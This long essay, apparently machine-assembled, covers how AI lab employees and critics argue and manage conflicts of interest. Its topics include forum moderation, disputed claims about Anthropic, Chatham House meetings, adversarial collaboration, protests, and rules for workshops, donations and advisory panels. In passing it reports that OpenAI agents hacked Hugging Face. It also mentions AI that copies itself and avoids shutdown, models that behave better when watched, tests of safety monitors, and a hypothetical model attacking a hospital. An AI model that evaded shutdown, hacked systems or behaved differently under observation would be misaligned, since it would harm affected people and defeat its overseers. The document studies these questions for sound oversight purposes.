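Another reader replied that better manners would help only a little. The reader said Anthropic's leaders should choose a place to answer general criticism, such as a comment section on chief executive Dario Amodei's blog or a quarterly question session on LessWrong. Until they reliably answered criticism there, including the strongest objections, the reader expected it to keep appearing in other threads.

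I think the reply is right about the cause. An employee who can't speak for the company is a poor target for complaints about its strategy, but may be the only one available. In a later thread, an OpenAI employee said that the comments were the wrong place to argue about whether the company was trustworthy. When asked where to do it instead, the employee mentioned panels, podcasts and question sessions on Reddit. Someone then asked for an example of an OpenAI leader facing a series of serious questions about the company's opposition to regulation in any of those settings. A series matters because a leader who answers one question and moves on has not really been cross-examined.

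### Whether to delete harsh comments

Moderators have to decide how much rudeness to tolerate from someone with a good point. Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, and Oliver Habryka debated this in a published dialogue about an earlier post by Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI and wanted to correct misconceptions about it. One commenter had parodied the post as a statement from a friend of a Philip Morris employee, conceding that Philip Morris was the world's largest cigarette maker. Alfour had asked Habryka to delete some of the comments.

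Alfour thought a host should not let guests walk into treatment that would have kept them away if they had known about it. In his view, LessWrong should tell OpenAI's staff if it wanted them to leave. If it wanted them to stay, it should keep to its usual standards even when the target was OpenAI.

Habryka refused to delete the comments because he considered them substantial criticism. The parody suggested that companies often write such posts to knock down weak versions of the case against them. He compared LessWrong to a journal that reviews papers after publication, and removing criticism to skipping peer review. He would be strict about aggression when people could easily discuss the subject calmly, but would tolerate a clumsy, angry comment if nobody would otherwise make the point. According to Habryka, Hilton himself had not wanted the comments removed.

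Habryka's rule protects unpopular criticism, but a moderator applying it has to guess whether a calmer person would have made the same point. Alfour, who had misread earlier decisions as hostility to OpenAI, asked for a single page explaining the policy. He also suggested displaying the most pressing questions for a particular person, so that someone facing dozens of comments would not appear to lack answers. This would suit the question sessions proposed for Anthropic's leaders, as long as readers chose the questions.

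### The post that called Anthropic untrustworthy

In late November 2025, Mikhail Samin published a long post on LessWrong arguing that Anthropic's leaders had misled employees, investors and lawmakers. He asked capabilities staff to consider stopping that work or to press for stronger governance. The post drew on public documents, unnamed sources and Samin's own inferences, and readers can check some of these much more easily than others.

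| Allegation | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 safety policy promised to plan its finances for a possible pause in training, and a later version dropped the promise without announcing it | Compare the two versions and the published list of changes |
| Co-founder Jack Clark warned that a New York bill could hurt smaller companies, though it covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing to train | Compare Clark's statement with the bill |
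| Amodei gave early investors the impression that Anthropic would not release models that pushed the frontier | Ask the investors, though they may remember an intention as a promise |
| Clark pressed a congressman to override state AI laws | Find a witness or a document, since Samin did not name his sources |
| Anthropic is about as focused on commercial products as OpenAI | Agree on a measure first, such as the share of staff or computing power |

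Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that someone should collect the evidence, but he wanted fewer accusations with better support. He argued that "untrustworthy" was too vague because it was unclear whether Samin was comparing Anthropic with other labs, with companies in general or with some ideal. Ngo preferred critics to name a clear standard and show how the company had broken it, since people on both sides could then agree on what had happened. He also pointed out that leaders sometimes change their minds honestly.

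Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares and that he was friends with the founders of a biotechnology company Samin had criticised. This gave readers a reason to be careful, but it did not weaken his point that Samin should separate evidence from inference. Ngo then speculated about whether Samin's being Russian led him to assume bad faith. Samin objected, and another reader complained that guesses about people's psychology were distracting everyone from the documents. Ngo's comment would have been stronger without its own inference from nationality.

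One defender of the post argued that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then gone against them, so its leaders' intentions didn't matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the next promise. Another thought readers should never take company leaders' statements at face value, and was frustrated that LessWrong users kept assuming good faith. Samin insisted that a blunt conclusion can be true and asked to be shown specific errors. When a reader pointed out that a quotation attributed to an Anthropic employee was someone else's recollection of a conversation, Samin removed it and apologised.

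An Anthropic employee on the alignment team also disputed the post. Samin had written that the company lobbied to water down SB 1047, a California safety bill, that it tried to kill the bill, and that it behaved better than its rivals only because of internal pressure. The employee called the first claim complicated and the other two false, and mentioned non-public information that pointed "in very different directions". Another reader complained that this amounted to asking people to defer to the employee's judgement. Readers could not check either Samin's anonymous sources or the employee's private information.

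One commenter turned the general charge into questions an employee could investigate: which people inside Anthropic others can trust to run a project carefully, where leaders present events in a self-serving way without noticing, and which tasks nobody has taken on. An employee who isn't convinced that the company is corrupt could still work on these questions.

Under the strictest proposed standard, anyone who damages a person's or an organisation's reputation on LessWrong should cite sources as a journalist would. In another thread, an opponent called this a selective demand for rigour that would bias the forum towards praise. The reply was that a higher standard of evidence makes criticism more accurate without making it milder. Both arguments are partly right. Reassuring claims about a lab should need sources too, because a forum that demanded them only for criticism would repeat the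 asymmetry that former OpenAI staff described in their company's vetting of papers.

### The Chatham House Rule

Lab employees may be more candid in a closed meeting than on a public forum. Many such meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present.

The host announces the Chatham House Rule before the discussion starts, and may apply it to only part of a meeting. Participants can then repeat what they heard in articles, conversations or policy papers, which they couldn't do after an off-the-record meeting. Enforcement depends on trust and the threat of not being invited again, according to Political Dictionary's *chatham house rule*. Chatham House holds most of its own events on the record, and "only a small proportion" of its meetings use the Rule, according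 to its *Code of conduct*.

The Rule works well for opinions but badly for facts about a speaker's own employer. Suppose an engineer tells a meeting, "My company cut its last safety test short." A critic who names the company has probably revealed the engineer's affiliation. If the critic writes only that "a lab" cut a test short, readers can't tell which company to question or hold responsible.

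The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, has tried to combine the Rule with public debate. About 350 people attended in 2025, according to Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve*. Admission is by invitation, and the organisers choose participants with different opinions and kinds of influence. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve* page listed speakers for October 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from the campaign groups Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute. The organisers recorded some sessions and put others on a separate track under the Rule, where speakers could "go beyond their public positions". Journalists could attend but wore press badges by default.

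Some of what the lab employees said there was alarming. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that one lab leader had become much more worried about losing control of AI after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A friend at a major lab told Pariser that all the companies had plans for controlling their models for the next 14 months, "but nobody has a reasonable plan after that." Such remarks help critics because they reveal doubts that a company's published safety policy may not express.

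But readers don't know which company the lab leader runs, or whether that company has acted on the worry. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, described an emerging push at the conference to limit how intelligent AI models may become. *Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026) adds that several speakers raised the idea in sessions under the Rule, so Newton could not identify them. Support from lab executives would be major news, and anyone could compare it with their companies' lobbying, while support from academics would be much less surprising.

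Samin had accused Anthropic's leaders of telling different audiences different things, and the Rule makes such inconsistency harder to expose. Pariser offered a partial remedy by inviting speakers to come forward if they wanted credit. A conference could ask every speaker afterwards which remarks they would put on the record. Those who declined would lose nothing, and critics would have some statements they could cite later.

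Invitation-only meetings also leave people out. The Curve's published speaker list, which was still incomplete, included nobody from PauseAI or Stop AI, and individual tickets cost $450 to $1,200 before discounts. Less formal meetings may reach a wider group. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes an October picnic where people from AI start-ups, large technology companies, research non-profits and activist groups discussed how to prevent an AI catastrophe.

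### Adversarial collaboration

Frank conversation doesn't settle a factual dispute if each side can explain away whatever happens next. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to prevent this by designing a test together. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman set out a procedure for doing so in a 2001 paper in *Psychological Science*.

The psychologists Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about a famous reasoning error. Many people who read a description of a politically active woman called Linda judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked how many women out of 100 were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. He also thought some people had misunderstood the word "and". Kahneman expected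 the error to survive in some conditions. Mellers acted as arbiter.

Their recommended procedure has roughly these steps:

1. The opponents agree on a first study and on which results would change their minds, at least a little.
2. The arbiter records their predictions, so that nobody can later misremember them.
3. Both sides accept in advance that the first study may be inconclusive, and each may propose another.
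4. They publish a joint paper. The arbiter describes the agreed results, and the opponents write separate comments of limited length if they still disagree.
5. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.

The experiments narrowed the dispute, but Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently. Having an arbiter hold the data would be especially valuable in AI. Companies could withdraw silently from METR's pilot, whereas an arbiter who already had the data could publish even if they withdrew.

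The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, adapted the method to AI risk in 2023 and published the results in 2024. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people, half of them experts worried about AI and half sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks the participants read and discussed each other's arguments and searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the danger.

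| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The gap between participants' estimates of the risk by 2100 shrank by about five percentage points, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussion. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one point of the remaining 20-point gap.

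A few weeks of good discussion did not produce agreement, but it did identify part of the disagreement. The two groups gave fairly similar estimates of severe harm over 1,000 years, even though the worried group's estimate for this century was more than 150 times the sceptics'. They disagreed more about how soon AI could be disastrous, and in what form, than about whether it ever could be.

The exercise did not set lab employees against critics. A dispute between those groups may be easier to test if it concerns a particular safeguard. For example, a lab and a critic could agree that an outsider will plant 50 attacks in the company's logs and that the monitoring system must catch at least 45. Broad questions about extinction will take longer to test, but METR's 2026 findings on rogue deployments bear on the crux about AI avoiding shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether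 evidence changes their views more than argument did.

### Protests and hunger strikes

Some critics think they have argued enough and have turned to protest. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with Stop AI, began a roughly month-long hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices. Michael Trazzi held a shorter strike at Google DeepMind in London, with the narrower demand that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, state publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other major developers agreed to stop too.

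Neither company met the strikers' demands at the time. But in January 2026, Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. This was close to what Trazzi had requested, though it didn't commit DeepMind to anything and there is no evidence that the strike prompted it. A conditional demand has an advantage over a demand to shut down, because sympathetic employees can support it without asking their company to stop while its rivals continue.

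Campaigners disagree about whether to break the law. PauseAI forbids it, while Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. In November 2025, an investigator from San Francisco's public defender's office walked on stage during a public event to serve OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena in their criminal case. A blockade gets more attention than a legal protest, but it makes life harder for receptionists and guards who have no say over AI policy.

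### Calls for employees to withhold work

After OpenAI agreed terms with the US military, one LessWrong post urged the company's staff to put pressure on it from inside. The post argued that they had a duty to stop doing good work, but did not ask them to resign. It recommended ignoring problems that weren't their job, approving AI-written code without careful review and spending their time on office politics.

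A commenter who had protested outside OpenAI's offices objected strongly to employees secretly working badly. The commenter argued that this deceives the colleagues who rely on them, and that employees who think the company is harmful can quit instead. The commenter added that people who deceive an employer, even for good reasons, give everyone else reason to wonder when they will do it again.

Others defended part of the idea, arguing that employees promise to do certain work for pay, not to maximise the company's success, so refusing unpaid extra effort involves no lie. They distinguished this from planting security flaws or getting competent colleagues fired. One commenter added that OpenAI had broken employees' trust first by abandoning the charitable purpose people had joined it for.

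Open refusal is much easier to defend than pretending to review code. A manager who knows that a researcher won't work on a military project can reassign the task, but one who wrongly believes that the code has been reviewed may release something dangerous. Another commenter raised the worry about less careful rivals, and added that deliberately poor alignment research would be among the worst forms of protest. Secret sabotage would also give labs a reason to trust all their safety-minded employees less.

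### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can pressure critics too. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode who had campaigned for California's SB 53. OpenAI was investigating whether Musk directed or influenced such groups, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

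OpenAI had some basis for seeking evidence from Encode, because Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and American courts let the parties to a lawsuit request evidence from outsiders. Encode denied that Musk had funded it. But Calvin said OpenAI also wanted his communications about SB 53 and his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI could have used a much narrower request to investigate whether Musk had funded Encode.

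The demand for messages is especially serious for critics who rely on inside information. Even if a court eventually limits a subpoena, a small non-profit has to pay lawyers to fight it, and former employees may stop talking in the meantime. Joshua Achiam, then still at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career. Encode's co-executive director and several OpenAI staff were still listed together as speakers for The Curve a year later.

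### Violence against AI executives

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside, according to a criminal complaint described by Platformer. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Such acts are a matter for police and prosecutors, but the attacks also changed the argument over how critics should speak.

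Altman responded with a blog post that welcomed good-faith criticism and accepted that fear of AI was justified. He also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses in his columns that his fiancé works at Anthropic, condemned the violence as morally wrong and ineffective but found the appeal for calm hollow. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

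Newton argued that people who can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are less likely to turn to violence, and that OpenAI had repeatedly fought such laws. This is plausible for the public in general, though it may explain little about one disturbed attacker. Altman's request combined how critics treat people with how much danger they describe. Critics can stop threatening or dehumanising people without lowering their estimate of the danger, and asking them to understate a risk they believe in would make the debate less honest.

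PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about whether protesters should block doorways, but both oppose violence and condemned it after the 2025 threat against OpenAI.

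## Which lessons carry over to AI, with rules for particular settings

Tobacco control has the strictest rules of any field covered so far. Whether the AI field should copy them depends partly on how closely AI companies resemble cigarette makers.

### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, argue that large technology firms' funding of universities serves the same ends as tobacco companies' funding did. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a Philip Morris scheme to recruit scientists to oppose rules on second-hand smoke. They identified four aims of the tobacco companies from existing research and looked for a counterpart to each among technology firms.

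| What tobacco companies wanted from universities | Counterpart in technology |
|---|---|
| To look socially responsible | Google, Microsoft and other firms founded the Partnership on AI, whose non-profit members complained that they had no power in it |
| To influence events and decisions | All but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with past or present ties to these firms |
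| To steer scientists' questions | Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone" |
| To find sympathetic academics | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his foundation should fund |

The brothers also searched the CVs and web pages of computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could trace the funding of 33 who had written about AI ethics, and 19 of those (58%) had at some point received money from a large technology firm. Another 16 ethics authors gave too little information to tell, and if none of them had such funding, the share would fall to 39%. The share was also 58% among AI researchers in general (48 of 83), so there is no sign here that companies singled out people who study ethics.

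The numbers measure exposure to industry money, not bias. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded academics, as Cochrane did for drug trials. They also had no equivalent of the tobacco companies' internal documents, and they say they can't prove intent. They argue that the money distorts research whether or not anyone means it to.

Industry has become more prominent in the field since then. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that about 28% of language-processing papers in that period had an industry author, and more than a third did in 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate labs dominate citations in safety and reliability research even more than in generative AI as a whole. But other researchers may cite the labs because their work is good, and *Big Tech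 influence over AI research revisited* (2023) cautions that the benefits of large firms' influence deserve as much attention as the dangers.

The comparison with tobacco has annoyed many people. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reports that academics at one conference rejected the brothers' argument as "conspiratorial". This is unfair, since the argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy, but the brothers invited the charge by admitting they chose tobacco partly to exploit readers' "negative gut reaction". Axios (2021), in *Why Big Tech is harder to rein in than tobacco*, raises the more practical objection that cigarette makers sold much the same product year after year, while technology firms' products and harms vary and keep changing.

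Tobacco companies insisted that the evidence of harm was too weak, whereas several AI executives warn that their technology could end civilisation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, regards these warnings as another form of lobbying. He argues that they distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes, and make the companies look like the only ones who can control the danger. He points out that executives raised the alarm in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of those who called for a moratorium observed one.

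However, a company in a race has an obvious reason not to stop alone, and people outside the labs had voiced the same fear years before the labs existed. A company's warning can be true even if it also serves the company's interests. Critics can test a company's sincerity by checking whether it supports laws that would restrict its own models.

### Five differences and what they change

AI differs from tobacco in ways that affect each remedy differently.

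| Difference | Disclosure | Role limits | Exclusion | Firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much safety research needs lab access | Stronger case | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger |
| Many employees share the critics' concerns | Little change | Little change | Weaker | Little change |
| The worst harms are forecasts | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger |
| Employees hold very valuable shares | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger, but only for auditors and similar bodies | Stronger |
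| Events outrun peer review | Stronger | Weaker if they delay urgent work | Weaker | Stronger if both sides agree on them in advance |

**Access.** Outsiders proved without the tobacco companies' help that smoking kills, and AI researchers can do some of their work without the labs' help. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a lab notes that theoretical work doesn't need a lab, and that Redwood Research, which is not a lab, pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it gains if labs accept this argument, but it is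 right that a test just before release comes too late to prevent an accident during development.

The labs have begun to offer more access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. The more an evaluator depends on such access, the more it needs a contract that protects its findings.

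A lab engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier* shares some of the critics' concerns and has little in common with a tobacco executive who denied that smoking causes cancer. Critics would lose an ally by excluding her. But she should still disclose her job, because she could fear AI and still want her company to win. Her opinions may also change. The researcher about to join a lab expected people's views to drift towards their colleagues' views, perhaps without their noticing.

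**Forecasts.** The gravest harms that critics predict have not happened. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, who rated human extinction as a high risk but less imminent than biased decisions or the loss of human skills. An expert's interests can influence a forecast more easily than a count of deaths, because years may pass before events prove the forecast wrong. Uncertainty about these harms also makes it harder to justify excluding an entire industry.

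**Equity.** If a new law cut a lab's value by 5%, an employee with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000. That is ten times what the *New England Journal* let its review authors accept from a relevant company in a year. Medicine's usual remedy is to sell the shares, but staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have had few chances to sell, so they may need to step aside from a decision instead.

METR reported on the Hugging Face breach within weeks, while peer review often takes many months. Most of the argument therefore happens in blog posts and company reports, where a journal's ban on lab authors would not apply. A three-year reanalysis like the Health Effects Institute's could end after the model under study had gone out of use. AI researchers need to have declarations and contracts in place before something goes wrong.

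### The critics' own interests

Critics have conflicts of interest too. Those whose funder owns lab shares, or who hope to work at a lab, have a reason to be gentle, while those with a campaign salary or a reputation for predicting disaster have a reason to sound alarmed. Some critics have both kinds of interest, and the two may not cancel out.

Rival companies can also pay for criticism. Google once dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability because it was funded by Oracle, which stood to gain from hurting Google. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google was making the same argument they do, that a funder's interests distort research. Critics also often come from inside the industry. Mohamed Abdalla, for example, disclosed in their paper an internship at Google and support from the Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry.

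People who evaluate AI systems benefit when governments require more evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that outside evaluation should extend well beyond frontier models. All four of its authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. They may be right, but readers should know about this affiliation.

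Few people dispute that critics should declare financial interests, but it is harder to decide whether they should also declare beliefs, friendships and ambitions. In *PLOS Biology* in 2016, Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued that a non-financial interest is not a conflict of interest. They reasoned that everyone has beliefs and a career, that nobody can sell these as they could sell shares, and that long lists of personal interests distract readers from financial ones. Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth disagreed in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2018, warning that non-financial interests can do serious harm and are often entangled with financial ones.

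Either position causes trouble if AI researchers apply it without limits. If beliefs count as conflicts of interest, a company can demand the removal of anyone who has called AI dangerous. If only money counts, an unpaid board member of a campaign has nothing to declare. A sensible compromise is to declare roles and relationships that a stranger could verify, such as a board seat, a pending job application or a partner who works at a lab. Critics could leave out general beliefs, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also treats separately from conflicts of interest.

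This compromise doesn't cover researchers who hope to work at a lab but haven't applied. But so many people want jobs on the labs' safety teams that readers would learn little if researchers declared this hope. Critics whose reputations rest on a forecast are a harder case. A critic who has publicly predicted a catastrophe by 2030 should mention the prediction when writing about evidence that bears on it, and should let someone else judge whether it came true.

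*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates AI companies' openness, is a good model for declaring ties to companies. It lists each author's past and present affiliations by name and notes when an author has none. A critic could add campaign roles in the same format.

### A lab employee comments on a technical post

Suppose a critic posts an experiment suggesting that a common monitoring method misses a third of attacks. An employee of a lab that uses the method replies that the critic tested an outdated version.

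The employee should name the lab in their forum profile, and mention their job and any shares they hold in the company in the comment if the topic affects the company's products or the laws it faces. The employee's role needs no further limits, because a comment doesn't decide anything. The disclosure may not change many readers' opinions of the argument, judging by John and colleagues' peer-review trial. It mainly helps people who later want to know whether lab staff defended the method more often than others did.

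Disclosing an employer takes seconds, but it may turn a technical discussion into an attack on that employer. Moderators can reduce this risk by moving complaints about the company to a separate thread.

The critic can judge the claim about the outdated version without considering who made it, because the critic can rerun the experiment. But if the employee writes, "Our internal tests show that the method is fine," nobody outside the lab can check that. Readers therefore need to know about the employee's tie to the lab, and the critic can reasonably give the claim little weight until the lab releases some data.

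### A closed workshop on a lab's safety policy

A lab invites 20 outsiders, several of them critics, to spend a day discussing its draft safety policy under the Chatham House Rule.

The critics should accept if the lab agrees to announce the meeting and to publish a written reply to the main criticisms. An outsider should chair the meeting. Employees should present the draft and answer questions, then leave while the outsiders decide what to recommend. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. We can't tell from recounts of FDA votes whether members with conflicts persuaded others, so it is safer to keep people with conflicts out of the final discussion as well as the vote.

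Employees may be less frank if they know the company has to reply in public. Critics who have read a confidential draft may find it hard to criticise the policy freely until the company releases it.

Some critics would refuse to attend because the company can boast about their presence whatever they say. Access Now, a human rights group, left the Partnership on AI after finding that membership had not changed the companies' attitudes. That is a strong argument against joining a permanent partnership, but a weaker one against attending a single meeting after which the company publishes a reply. If the reply ignores the critics' main points, they should decline the next invitation and explain why.

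### A joint paper using an unreleased model

A university group wants to test whether a lab's unreleased model behaves better when it suspects it is being watched. The lab offers access, free computing power and two co-authors.

Before the first experiment, the two sides should sign a contract that lets the academics publish after a short review for security risks and trade secrets. The company should have no veto over the conclusions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, similarly asks for evaluators to have full editorial control, openness about the terms of access, and no reward that depends on the findings. Academics without financial ties to the company should also choose the test cases and take the first and last places on the author list, as Cochrane requires for its reviews.

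The academics also need to verify what the lab gives them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta once gave researchers a dataset that was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. During the 2020 election studies, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the public. Registering the analysis in advance would not have prevented either problem. For an AI model, an independent party could keep a fixed copy of the logs and confirm that the lab did not change the model during the study.

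These terms take up lab staff's time and create some risk of leaks, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges. A lab may refuse them, in which case nobody outside the lab studies the model before its release.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* makes the more radical objection that most safety work at the labs "enables or excuses continued scaling". On this view, even an honest joint paper makes a dangerous company look responsible. Good terms for the collaboration can't fully answer this, but a paper that the lab can't block might also embarrass it, and the academics can choose a question where a bad result would be a reason to delay the release.

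### A donation from an employee with equity

An engineer at Anthropic who still owns shares in the company offers $500,000 to a safety group with an annual budget of $2 million.

If the group evaluates or rates Anthropic, it should refuse the gift. METR rejects such gifts, and Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially. If the group trains researchers or campaigns for legislation, it can accept the money in cash, publish the source, and limit how much of its budget comes from people with a stake in any one lab. A 10% limit would let it spend up to $200,000 a year from such donors. Spreading the gift over three years would use about $167,000 a year, or 8.3% of the budget, leaving little room for other gifts from Anthropic's shareholders.

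The limit should cover investors as well as employees, since both gain when the share price rises.

Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that unless everyone gives up industry money together, "whoever acts first is most likely to get harmed". He suggested a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities. AI safety donors could set up a similar pool, with independent reviewers choosing the recipients.

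The donor might reasonably feel insulted, especially if she wants stricter regulation than the group does. But the group can't verify her motives, and it would have to apply the same rule to the next donor, who may want weaker regulation.

### An employee shares a confidential worry

Over dinner, a lab employee tells a critic that a manager overruled a failed safety test. The employee doesn't want to be named but thinks someone should know.

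The critic should not publish the story the next day or press for documents. The employee first needs a lawyer's advice and then a legally protected channel, which in California may be the attorney general. The critic should agree with the employee on what may be repeated. The critic should also ask someone independent to check the claim, because the critic also has an interest in the story, which would help the campaign.

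Embedded evaluators could become another channel. An employee might tell a METR researcher about a failed test, and the researcher, who already has access to the relevant records, could look for it without revealing who mentioned it. But the evaluator's contract would first have to protect such conversations, since California's whistleblower law probably doesn't.

This approach is slow, and regulators will file some warnings without acting on them. The public learned about Facebook's research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked it. But she also took her documents to the US securities regulator, so reporting to an authority doesn't rule out going public later. When people face immediate danger, employees should warn them first. For example, an employee who knows that a model is attacking a hospital should warn the hospital before the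 regulator, as Nancy Olivieri warned her patients.

### A panel that advises a government

In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which lets a state agency designate independent organisations to verify AI systems. The law doesn't require companies to use them, but Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028, so official approval could soon be worth a lot of money. Suppose California appoints 11 people to advise on which organisations should qualify.

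Nobody should chair the panel or vote on it while taking pay from a frontier lab, holding shares in one, or working for an organisation seeking approval. The same should apply to paid staff of a group campaigning on the question. All of them can give evidence in public and answer questions. People with strong opinions but no such ties can vote, provided the state chooses members who disagree with each other. An office outside the agency should publish the declarations of interest and decide who must step aside.

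The panel also needs a rule for personal relationships. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. A panel member whose partner or housemate works for an applicant, or for a lab that the applicant audits, should sit out that decision but not the others.

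The state would lose the votes of many people who know the subject best. Defenders of the industry could argue that the remaining members would understand less and so defer more to the labs' witnesses, which would give the companies more influence. This is a serious risk in a field where so much knowledge is private. The state can reduce it by giving the panel technical staff and the power to demand documents. Neuman and colleagues' study of medical guidelines found that government-sponsored panels had far fewer members with conflicts of interest, which suggests that suitable people can be found. If California still can't fill all 11 seats, it should appoint a smaller panel rather than give votes to people with a stake in the answer.
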